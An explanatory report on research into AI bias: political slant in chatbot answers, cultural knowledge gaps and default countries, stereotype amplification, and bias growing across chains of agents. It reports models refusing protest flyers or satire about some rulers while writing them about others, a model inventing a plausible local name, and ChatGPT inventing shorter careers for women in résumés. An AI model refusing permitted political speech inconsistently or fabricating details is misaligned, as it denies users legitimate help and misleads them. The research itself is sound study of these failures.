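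OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it normally has more space for context. The 30-word limit is a weakness of the test, but it did not force models to take sides, because Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into its answers.

Vetto, an AI testing company, got almost the opposite ranking from long conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Another model played the user, and a panel of four models judged neutrality against 11 criteria.

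| Company | Washington Post: short answers | Vetto: long conversations passed at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Google | both sides in more than 90% | 30% |
| Anthropic | both sides in 57%, only left in 43% | 57% |
| OpenAI | only left in 80% | 34% |
| xAI | only left more often than only right | 72% |

The two tests may have used different versions of each company's model, and they measured different skills. A model may list both sides of an issue when asked once but still give way to a user who keeps arguing, so a neutral result in one test does not imply a neutral result in the other.

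The meaning of "left" and "right" also varies by country. Canada has had single-payer health care for decades under governments of both its main parties. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models generated arguments against the death penalty, which every member of the European Union has abolished. An answer considered left-leaning in Ohio may therefore be ordinary in Toronto. A model tuned to the American centre would pass the Post's test but could look slanted to many people in other countries.

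### Forced choices between candidates

On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The team told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The models could search the web, and they answered three times for each race.

In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026) used Convovo's published data to calculate how often GPT and Grok named candidates from each major party. When GPT picked a major-party candidate, it named the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%). Grok named the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). These figures exclude refusals, of which GPT gave 313 and Grok 375. Across all 1,437 answers from each model, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time.

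OpenAI objected that a test through the API, the connection that programmers use, does not show what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo's own check supports this, since both companies' chat apps refused the same question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, also supports it. In the audit, 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The objection does not cover products that other companies build on the API, some of which may give news or civic information.

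The choices also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because that version changed two things, the result doesn't show which change mattered.

Even so, the split is strong evidence for one part of Musk's view, that developers add the bias. Both models learned from much of the same human record and could search the same web, yet they favoured opposite parties. The cause could be post-training, the search tools or hidden instructions, all of which the developers control. (Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove.) The split is much weaker evidence for the other part of his view, that a developer who objects to bias will build a neutral machine.

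### Criticism of rulers

A test of left and right cannot detect every political slant. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compares requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). When researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the repressive places and 14% of requests about the freer ones.

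The Associated Press (2026) reported that Claude wrote a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader. Some models' responses cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models wrote the pamphlet when the leader was Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's response cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the researchers were writing in English from Australia.

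When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the freer governments than the autocratic ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in repressive countries, but usually because of the danger to the protester. The Board could not determine the cause, and lists training data, the interaction of different tuning methods and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Its summary lists models from five of the companies as showing the pattern, but none from xAI.

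Few engineers at Google or Anthropic are likely to have wanted to prevent limericks criticizing the Thai king. If their tuning is responsible, the most likely explanation is general caution about legal risk and safety. In that case, developers would have added a political bias without a political aim, and hiring engineers with different politics would not remove it.

### Whether refusing a stereotype is a bias

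If someone asks whether members of an ethnic group are lazy, a model trained only to continue web text might say yes, because many people have written so. Post-training teaches the model to object. Musk's side can fairly say that the company added this objection, but the stereotype itself came from prejudiced writers, and no evidence supports it. The objection therefore brings the answer closer to the order's own standard of truth-seeking.

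If a user asks what share of engineers are women and the model refuses to answer or adjusts the figure, it hides a fact, and the order is right to call that a distortion. But many requests, such as one for a story about a nurse, have no fact to check, so someone has to choose what the model should aim for, as with the pictures of chief executives.

Testers can also check for equal treatment by changing one word in a request, such as the race it names. The order mentions a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is a double standard whatever one thinks of the request.

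Zajko partly agrees with the critics, though from the left. He argues that companies tuned their models against racism and sexism mainly to protect their reputations, after scandals such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 when users got it to produce racist messages. The tuning favours a particular, liberal idea of equality, and it leaves the prejudice in the underlying model, where determined users can still bring it out. He and Musk would disagree about whether removing the tuning is an improvement. Removing it would expose what the model learned from the web, which is not neutral either.

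### Whether an answer can be neutral

Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Post that most political questions have no known answer because people must add their values to the facts. Many scholars conclude that neutrality is impossible, arguing that a middle position is still a position and tends to help whichever side is stronger. Gemini showed the problem when it was asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It gave arguments for and against, while no other model offered a case for conquest.

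Some answers are still less partisan than others. Giving both main arguments about the electoral college is more even-handed than endorsing its abolition, and Americans in Hall's study preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party. Researchers can measure how evenly an answer treats two positions, but which positions deserve a place is an editorial judgment that such measurements can't settle.

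AI companies nevertheless promise balance. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Its published test compares the quality of a model's help on paired requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "objective by default", and estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of its answers showed any political bias. That figure doesn't contradict the Post's 80%, because OpenAI counted all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, and graded them by its own criteria.

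Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who cares more about harm to vulnerable people than about neutrality, wants companies to state the values they build in. The executive order's disclosure rule is similar, so disclosure may be the remedy with the widest support. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested letting users personalize ChatGPT, since "neutral" means different things to different people. The Princeton audit gives an early idea of the effect of personalization. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on, answers moved towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

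## Whose culture fills the answers, and at which stage of training

Developers can give a model a political slant without intending to. It is harder to tell whether they also decide whose culture fills its everyday answers, because a model can be biased towards a culture in several ways. It may contain more information about one country than another, use one country as its example when a question names none, reflect one society's values, or turn everyone's writing into one society's style. The evidence is much better for some of these biases than for others, and they do not always favour the same country.

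### Daily life in Ethiopia, Morocco and the United States

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a contest for AI systems, tested them on questions about food, family, school, work, sport and holidays in more than 30 pairs of a language and a region. A typical question was what time people in a certain country usually have dinner. Local people supplied the accepted answers without using search engines or language models. The organizers also ran GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, for comparison. It answered 80% of the questions about the United States correctly, compared with 42% of those about Ethiopia in English and 35% in Amharic.

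The rise from 12% may not be real progress. The questions about the United States and Ethiopia have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that some newer models were trained on the older questions. The winning entry for short answers, which gave GPT-5.2 retrieved passages about each region, scored 98% on Ethiopia and 100% on China. It averaged only 60% on the countries and languages that the organizers had just added, the same as plain GPT-4.1.

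The added countries are therefore a safer guide. These are some of GPT-4.1's scores:

| Country | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67% | 79% (French) |
| Ecuador | 61% | 53% (Spanish) |
| Ireland | 60% | 41% (Irish) |
| Egypt | 58% | 65% (Arabic) |
| Japan | 54% | 66% (Japanese) |
| Sri Lanka | 47% | 39% (Tamil) |
| Morocco | 43% | 31% (Arabic) |

GPT-4.1 did better in the local language for France, Egypt and Japan. It did better in English for Ireland and Sri Lanka, probably because the web has much less text in Irish and Tamil. It also did better in English for Ecuador and Morocco, which is more surprising because there is plenty of Spanish and Arabic online. But most of that text comes from other countries, so larger countries may crowd out smaller ones that share their language, much as English-speaking countries crowd out the rest of the world.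 The scoring may also have contributed, because it required answers to closely match local people's wording.

Models may also do worse on subjects that nobody has written about in English. Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WikiOriginQA* with questions that a program generated from Wikipedia. They assumed that knowledge belongs to the culture whose language edition had an article on it first. For example, the Japanese edition should have been the first edition to cover Kusatsu Onsen, a famous hot spring in Japan. The rule makes some mistakes, such as assigning Luxembourg to Pashto because of a missing link, but 96 of the 108 Japanese questions did concern Japan.

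Haneda and colleagues put the questions, translated into English, to GPT-5, several sizes of Qwen3 and the Japanese model LLM-jp. Most of the models did best on subjects that had appeared first in English. Among subjects from other languages, they tended to do better on those that also had an English article. GPT-5 gave an accepted answer to only 29 of the 108 Japanese questions, though a manual check found another 14 correct answers that used a different spelling or name.

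An English article could help because the model learned from it. The article could also just reflect fame, since well-known subjects are more likely to get one and would be easier anyway. Haneda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. The sample is also small, since only about 19 of the Japanese questions had a corresponding English article.

### A Bengali towel loses its name

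The language of a question can also make a model's answer less local. Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026), in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, collected 717 questions about Bengali culture from books, local encyclopedias, oral tradition and other sources, and wrote each in Bangla and English. They tested nine models that were fairly new in early 2026: GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They instructed each model to answer only from the cultural context of a Bengali community.

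The weavers of Jugihati in Gopalganj are known for a special *gamcha*, a handmade towel, called "Buti Gamcha". When one question asked for its name, GPT-5.4 answered, in effect, "Jugihati gamcha", which just combines the name of the place with the general word for the towel. Hasan and colleagues count this as a case of a more global account replacing a local one. A reader would wrongly believe they had learned the towel's name.

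But the "global" answer in this example is little more than generic, and does not come from a foreign culture. GPT-5.4 probably had not learned the name and made up a plausible one from the words of the question. It also gave much the same answer in Bangla.

For the questions with local or contested answers, Hasan and colleagues counted how often a model gave a globally dominant account in English but not in Bangla. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, this happened on 33% of the questions for GPT-5.4 and on 44% to 50% for the other models. When they repeated the test with a passage that contained the answer, the shift towards global accounts persisted, and for some models it grew, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

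The size of the effect is very uncertain. A related measure is how often a model fills a gap in its knowledge with a global account. For GPT-5.4's Bangla answers, the GPT judge put this rate at 21%, while a second AI judge, from Mistral, put it at 52%. A Bengali evaluator found more cases than either. Both AI judges rated the English answers worse than the Bangla ones for all nine models, but the human evaluator read only Bangla answers, so no person checked this comparison. An AI judge might rate an English answer as less local only because it says "towel" instead of *gamcha*.

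### Questions that name no country

Many requests don't specify a country, so the model has to choose one. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 such questions and had them translated into 24 languages. One question is about what values shape family life "in region/place", with instructions to be brief and choose the place. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, and was right in 98% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

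The eight tested models are no longer current: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next.

About two-thirds of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. A question in Greek, for example, usually got an answer about Greece. This is often what a user would want, and counting these answers would mostly show which languages the researchers had picked, so the researchers excluded them and counted only mentions of foreign countries. Across all eight models, Japan had about 13,300 mentions, the United States 9,500, and India and China 3,900 each.

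Japan was mentioned most often in the answers of five models, and the United States in those of GPT-4o-mini and Command R. The two countries tied in Gemini's answers. Japan also led the United States in English (2,893 mentions against 2,028, in 10,560 answers), so its lead is not just a result of the count leaving out American answers to English questions. Of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, each country led in 11. Japan mostly led in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as Chinese, Russian and French, and the United States in languages with little, such as Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

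The prominence of the United States is easy to explain, since so much of the web comes from there and so many people elsewhere write about it. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues do not establish why Japan ranks so high. Perhaps models told to choose a place tend to pick a colourful example, and writers in English have long used Japan as the standard example of a country with distinctive customs. The results by topic fit this guess fairly well, since Japan was near the top in most topics, including food and the arts, but fell to third or fourth in politics and history.

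This result complicates the claim that AI has a Western bias, because the models seem to favour countries that are rich and much written about, most but not all of which are Western. Anyone who counted only Western and non-Western references would take the many mentions of Japan as a sign of diversity, although Bolivia and Ethiopia would still be absent.

A model can mention a country often and still describe it as an outsider would. Japan is the default example, yet GPT-4.1 answered only 54% of the English questions about Japanese daily life correctly, about the same as for Saudi Arabia. One team in the contest noticed that models fell back on stereotypes of Japanese culture.

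### Autonomy and harmony

Values are harder to test than facts because there is no correct answer to compare with. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models consistently put individual ideals such as "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favoured relational ideals such as "Harmony". They warn that if developers align every model to one culture's standards, models may treat other people's customs as moral failings.

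The contrast is plausible, but it matches a familiar stereotype of East and West so neatly that it needs more checking than most. A model that ranks "Harmony" above "Autonomy" might still give the same advice as its rival to someone who doesn't want to live with their parents. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback. Comparing finished models cannot show how much each contributed, because Western and Chinese developers differ in their training text as well as in their raters. (State control of what people publish may also play a part.)

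### "Kindly do the needful"

The loss of regional style is easier to count. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They asked five small open models (Mistral-7B, Apertus-8B, DeepHat-7B, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-8B) to improve the texts, then checked what had happened to 108 expressions typical of English in India, Singapore or Nigeria. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

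When asked to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53% of these expressions. They removed 37% of the regional vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move something to an earlier time), but 72% of the expressions that convey politeness or social position, such as "Respected sir". Losing the second kind is arguably worse, because in Indian English "kindly" shows respect for someone's rank and "please" does not.

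Navneet and colleagues also report an overall loss of only 10%, but do not explain why it is so much lower than the 53%. The most likely reason is that the overall figure includes many texts that contained none of the expressions, since there were fewer than half as many expressions as texts. Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice" reduced the loss by 29%.

The user asked for some of this loss. A person who wants a text to sound more professional may be glad to see "discuss about" become "discuss", and Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties whether they minded. Their list also contained no American expressions, so the study cannot show whether the models change American style less than other styles or change them all to the same degree.

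Suggestions that appear while someone is typing could influence them more than a rewrite, because the writer hasn't yet settled on a phrase. Writers may not notice a cultural slant in the suggestions, especially if English is not their first language. Navneet and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-assisted writing was more uniform and had a less varied vocabulary, but uniform writing need not be Western. An experiment to show a pull towards Western phrasing has to give people in, say, India and the United States the same task with and without suggestions, and check whether the Indian texts become more like the American ones or both sets of texts move towards something else.

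### When the test changes the result

Critics of such tests object that a model's answers depend on how the tester asks, and the contest's results are good evidence for this. GPT-4.1 got 43% of the English questions about Morocco right when it had to write a short answer, but 85% when it could choose from four options. The options came from different countries, so it only had to recognize which one was Moroccan. The order of countries also changed, with Ecuador well behind Australia in short answers (61% against 72%) but well ahead in multiple choice (99% against 90%).

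One of the contest teams found that the order of the options matters too, and so does the scoring. People who marked another team's Persian answers rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer had, because Persian words take many forms and the scorer missed some of them.

Wording has a large effect even when a question has one right answer. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) asked 18 open models to name figures from ten mythologies, with five versions of each question in English and usually five more in a language of that culture. Within one language, the correlation between answering one version correctly and answering another correctly was 0.57, where 1 would mean that the wording made no difference. Between languages, the correlation was 0.29.

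The knowledge gap still runs in the same direction across tests. GPT-4.1 did worse on Morocco than on France in both formats, and the gap between the United States and Ethiopia appeared in tests of different models. But the size of the gap is not consistent, so the figures of 79% and 12% are not fixed values.

The preference for Japan and the United States is also fairly robust. It appeared in all eight models and in most of the 24 languages, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found it again in three other models using a quite different prompt. Which of the two countries comes first depends on the model and the language. For Bangla and English, the direction held across nine models and two AI judges, but humans still need to check it.

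This objection applies most strongly to claims about values. If rewording a question changes how many gods a model can name, the tester can still look up the gods. If rewording changes whether a model prefers autonomy or harmony, the tester has no reference to check against and can only repeat the test with many wordings, orders and tasks. Until researchers have done this for a named set of current models, the contrast between Western and Chinese values is best treated as a hypothesis.

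### The case for pretraining

An obvious possible cause of cultural bias in models' answers is the large share of English in the text they learn from. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Hausa has 94 million speakers but makes up only 0.003% of the web collection Common Crawl.

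This imbalance is probably the main cause of the gaps in knowledge. A model cannot learn what Moroccans eat for breakfast from text that never mentions it, and the better results on subjects with English articles support this explanation. The amount of text in a language also seems to affect the range of a model's examples. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models tended to mention more countries when answering in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84).

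### The case for post-training

Pretraining does not explain the default countries nearly as well. To find out when the preference for Japan arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put their English questions to eight open models, both before and after post-training. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, all now old. A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues text, so the researchers first showed it a few sample questions and answers, and ignored any country it copied from them.

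On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341 per 1,320 questions. The finished models named more countries than the base models, but a few countries made up a larger share of the mentions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more alike in their cultural outlook, wherever their developers come from.

Their own counts suggest something more interesting. Here are the averages for the three Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for the other five, which come from American and French companies:

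| Country mentioned | American and French models: base | Finished | Qwen models: base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 145 | 315 | 154 | 384 |
| United States | 201 | 361 | 463 | 312 |
| China | 85 | 27 | 45 | 214 |
| India | 158 | 99 | 126 | 79 |

Japan gained and India lost in both groups. But post-training moved the American and French models towards the United States and away from China, and moved Qwen in the opposite direction. Before post-training, Qwen mentioned China less than the other models did. This is good evidence that developers' choices in post-training affect which country a model treats as its default, and it supports the part of Musk's view that blames developers. It doesn't show that they intended this, since Alibaba may simply have used more example answers by Chinese writers.

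The OLMo models narrow the cause further because their developers also release a version from the middle of post-training, after the model has learned from example answers but before later tuning. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 in the base model to 395 after the example answers and 478 in the finished model, so most of the increase came during training on example answers.

Japan's rise in OLMo-3-7B cannot be explained by post-training merely exaggerating what was already there. The base model mentioned the United States 186 times, five times as often as Japan, so exaggeration alone should have favoured the United States. Exaggeration might explain the rise of the United States in some models, because finished models tend to give more predictable answers, and a country that was slightly ahead could end up far ahead.

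The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only English, and the base models gave no usable country for an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the finished models. The two kinds of model also received different prompts. When the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the base-model prompt, the results shifted somewhat, but Japan and the United States remained prominent.

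### Knowledge that a model holds but does not voice

Chelombitko and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models often contain the relevant knowledge but fail to produce it. They tested 18 fairly small models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 4, Phi-4, Qwen, Yi, OLMo and Aya, with questions about 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in each of ten mythologies.

The researchers first gave each model a sentence that links a name to a role, such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god", without mentioning the culture. They recorded the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads the name, and trained a simple classifier to guess the culture from them. Next they asked the model to choose the right name from ten, one per culture. Finally they asked it to write the name with no options to choose from. The average results were:

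| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Classifier identifies the culture from the model's internal numbers | 79% |
| Model chooses the right name from ten | 67% |
| Model writes the name itself | 26% |

Larger models had the same problem. Gemma-4-31B chose the right name 95% of the time but could write it only 43% of the time.

A further experiment tested where in the models the problem arises. A language model processes text in layers, each passing numbers to the next. Chelombitko and colleagues copied these numbers from a question about one culture into a question about another, one layer at a time, to see where the model began to rate the first culture's name as more likely. This happened mostly in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers infer that models represent the culture well enough but go wrong at the end, when they turn it into words.

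The classifier's 79% is less impressive given that a program that sees only the names can guess the culture 60% of the time, because spelling often hints at the culture. The classifier was also given the name, and recognizing that Ukko is Finnish is much easier than recalling that the Finnish sky god is called Ukko. The multiple-choice result is stronger evidence that the models hold the knowledge, because all ten options fit the role and only the culture distinguishes them. Even so, the gap between 67% and 26% could reflect the ordinary difference between recognizing and recalling, without any special suppression of minor cultures.

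The models also don't usually replace Ukko with Zeus. Their wrong answers tended to be refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right mythology. When a model got a name wrong in all five wordings, its wrong answers all began with the same word only about 1% of the time, so it was guessing rather than repeating a fixed substitute. The clearest sign of a dominant culture came from the Roman questions in the multiple-choice test, where the models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors, though Rome is not a neglected culture and its gods resemble the Greek ones.

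The models named Greek figures correctly 24 percentage points more often when the question was in English than in Greek, but they did slightly better on Finnish and Chinese figures when asked in Finnish and Chinese. Asking in both languages and counting a name as found if either worked recovered 36% more names than the better language alone. A model evidently has some knowledge that it can produce in one language but not another. This agrees with the finding that models mention more traditions when someone tells them to. Asking in both languages also gives developers an easy way to recover some of the facts that a model has learned but leaves out.

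Because nearly all 18 models had been through post-training, the study cannot show whether that stage causes the failure. Researchers could test this with OLMo, whose developers publish its training data and the versions from each stage. They could ask every version to complete a sentence about the Finnish sky god. If the base model reliably wrote "Ukko" and the finished one did not, post-training would be suppressing something the model had learned from the web. They could also search the example answers for mentions of Japan to see whether its lead comes from those examples.

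## Whether AI copies stereotypes or strengthens them

Post-training made a few countries far more prominent in models' answers, and something similar could happen to stereotypes. A model that only copies a stereotype from its training text leaves readers about as misinformed as the text itself would. A model that strengthened the stereotype would mislead them more, and the harm would grow if later models learned from its output.

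### The arithmetic of amplification

Suppose 70% of the sentences about a job in a collection of text describe a man. A model that has learned this perfectly will describe a man 70% of the time if it chooses words in proportion to their probability, and every time if it always picks the most likely word.

Many systems work somewhere between these extremes. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 nothing changes, and at *T* = 0.5 the program squares the odds. Odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, become 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If a second model learns from that output and uses the same setting, the odds become about 30 to 1, or 97%.

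Human text in the training data limits the effect. This table gives the share of men in each model's output in two cases. In the first, each later model learns only from the one before it. In the second, people write half of the new training text and still describe men 70% of the time.

| Model | Learns only from the previous model | Half of the text is by people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 84% |
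| Second | 97% | 92% |
| Third | 99.9% | 95% |
| Much later | nearly 100% | 96% |

Sharpening makes the most likely answer even more likely, and that answer may be the fair one. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, found that models' agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. This would be expected if the models usually rejected such statements, because more randomness would then make them agree more often. However, temperature had no simple effect when the models completed sentences.

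*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured sharpening in working diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. One of these models, LLaDA, proposes a word for each blank and by default keeps the proposals with the highest probability, so it tends to discard unusual words. The researchers had it write stories about people in 60 occupations and compared the share of women in the stories with the probability that the model gave to a woman. The odds changed roughly as if LLaDA had raised them to the power 1.8, which is close to the squaring in the example. Part of this change came from the temperature of 0.5 and part from the rule for keeping words.

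In their most striking result, the model gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story would be a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote had a female manager. Sharpening cannot explain this, because it would have raised the 66%. Che and colleagues traced the reversal partly to the order of writing. LLaDA filled in the words it was most confident about first, and those words made a man more likely before it had written any "he" or "she". When they made the program choose the character's gender first, using the model's own probabilities, the distortion largely disappeared. Most chatbots write from left to right and do not have this problem, but the experiment shows that a stereotype can grow without any change to the training data or the model.

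Image generators have a comparable setting, called guidance, which makes a picture follow the user's request more closely. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, guidance exaggerated the majority gender in 75% of cases for jobs held mostly by men and in 71% for jobs held mostly by women.

### Training a model on its own biographies

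The table above assumes that each model learns its training text perfectly, but real models do not. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026) tested the loop with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version, each new biography started with the opening words of a human-written one. In the other, the model received three human-written examples and wrote the whole biography itself.

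| Measure | After training on human text | Five rounds, human openings | Five rounds, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between women and men in how well the model recognizes their profession (0 is equal) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Score on a broader test of social bias | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| How often it prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences about gender (50% is neutral) | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
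| General knowledge (25% is guessing) | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

So the bias grew clearly on the broader test, grew in only one version for professions, and hardly changed for pairs of sentences. Proskurina and colleagues warn that bias can increase before a model shows obvious damage. Their first round supports this, since the gap for professions rose to about 16 in both versions while general knowledge fell only slightly. But by the third round the knowledge score had dropped to 36% in one version and 29% in the other, which a developer would surely notice. The experiment also replaced the whole training set in every round, so developers who keep plenty of human text should see a weaker effect.

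### Younger women and older men

Researchers need reliable data about the world to tell whether a stereotype exaggerates it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a stereotype that can be checked in this way, that working women are younger than working men. US census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between women and men across the workforce.

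Researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The largest set came from Google searches for 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours, and 6,392 paid workers judged the age and gender of the faces. On average they judged the women younger than the men, and the age gap was about twice as large in pictures from Wikipedia as in those from Google. Because people can misjudge ages, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These photographs may accurately reflect whom the entertainment industry hires, so they are better evidence of inequality in that industry than of distortion by websites.

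The comparison with the census is inexact because the government had published ages by gender for five broad industries, but not for each occupation. In sales, women were older than men in every year the researchers checked, while Google's pictures showed men as older. However, the pictures came from the international web, and the census figures covered American workers. The age gap in the pictures was wider for jobs with higher status and pay, but those correlations were weak, at around 0.1.

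The same association appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the kinds of people more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" was near the old and male end. Guilbeault and colleagues found similar patterns in eight other models, from early word embeddings to GPT-4.

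In November 2023, 459 Americans took part in an experiment on how such pictures affect beliefs. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars, then made similar estimates. The control group estimated that workers in jobs they associated with women were 2.15 years younger than workers in jobs they associated with men. The gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that had searched for occupations.

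That is a sizeable increase from one short session, but participants chose their own pictures. Those who already thought of a job as a young person's might have been more likely to pick a woman, which could account for some of the difference. The study did not test whether the effect lasted.

In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most were for applicants with typically male or female names, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience and more recent graduation dates. The women were also younger than applicants with no name, while the men were older.

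ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. Each additional year raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or roughly one point over 30 years. This effect is small, though it could decide a close contest. Older applicants also tend to have more experience, which is a fair reason for a higher score. The bias in the résumés themselves is more worrying, because ChatGPT invented shorter careers for women and then scored them on those careers.

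Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. It does so relative to the census, which shows no general age gap. But no one has measured how much younger women are than men in ChatGPT's training text, so the 1.6-year gap could be larger than the one in that text, the same or smaller. Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that it is nearly impossible to know exactly how the models acquire such biases because companies keep their training methods secret.

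### When agents review one another's work

In many AI systems, one agent now drafts an answer and others check it. The checkers might catch a prejudiced draft, but they might also be influenced by it.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested this with 70 scenarios, such as whom to prioritize for a visa or an organ transplant. Each scenario described three people who differed in age, gender and race. An agent divided a probability of 1 among them and gave its reasons, and the next agent read this before giving its own answer. The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each answer divided the probability. For three options, the coefficient is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, so an answer of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.27, and one of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.40.

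In a chain of four identical agents, the average score rose for seven of the eight models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.077 to 0.109, so the gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, the gap grew from 15 to 24 points. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell, from 0.149 to 0.119.

Li and colleagues then gave the agents different jobs. Having one agent critically review the earlier answers usually reduced bias for a while. With DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.116 for the first agent, 0.147 for the analyst, 0.091 for the reviewer and 0.148 for the agent that wrote the summary. Mixing two models amplified bias less than using the worse model alone, but more than using the better one alone. Amplification was stronger when agents saw every earlier opinion instead of only the last.

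A lopsided answer is not always prejudiced. In one example, agents marked down a job applicant who supposedly had 100 years of experience, which was reasonable because the claim is implausible. The instructions also told agents to consider age, race and gender, which encouraged them to discriminate. The chain the researchers examined most closely favoured younger people, women and Black people, so it did not simply copy the usual prejudices in old text. The experiment is good evidence that agents exaggerate one another's preferences, whatever those are.

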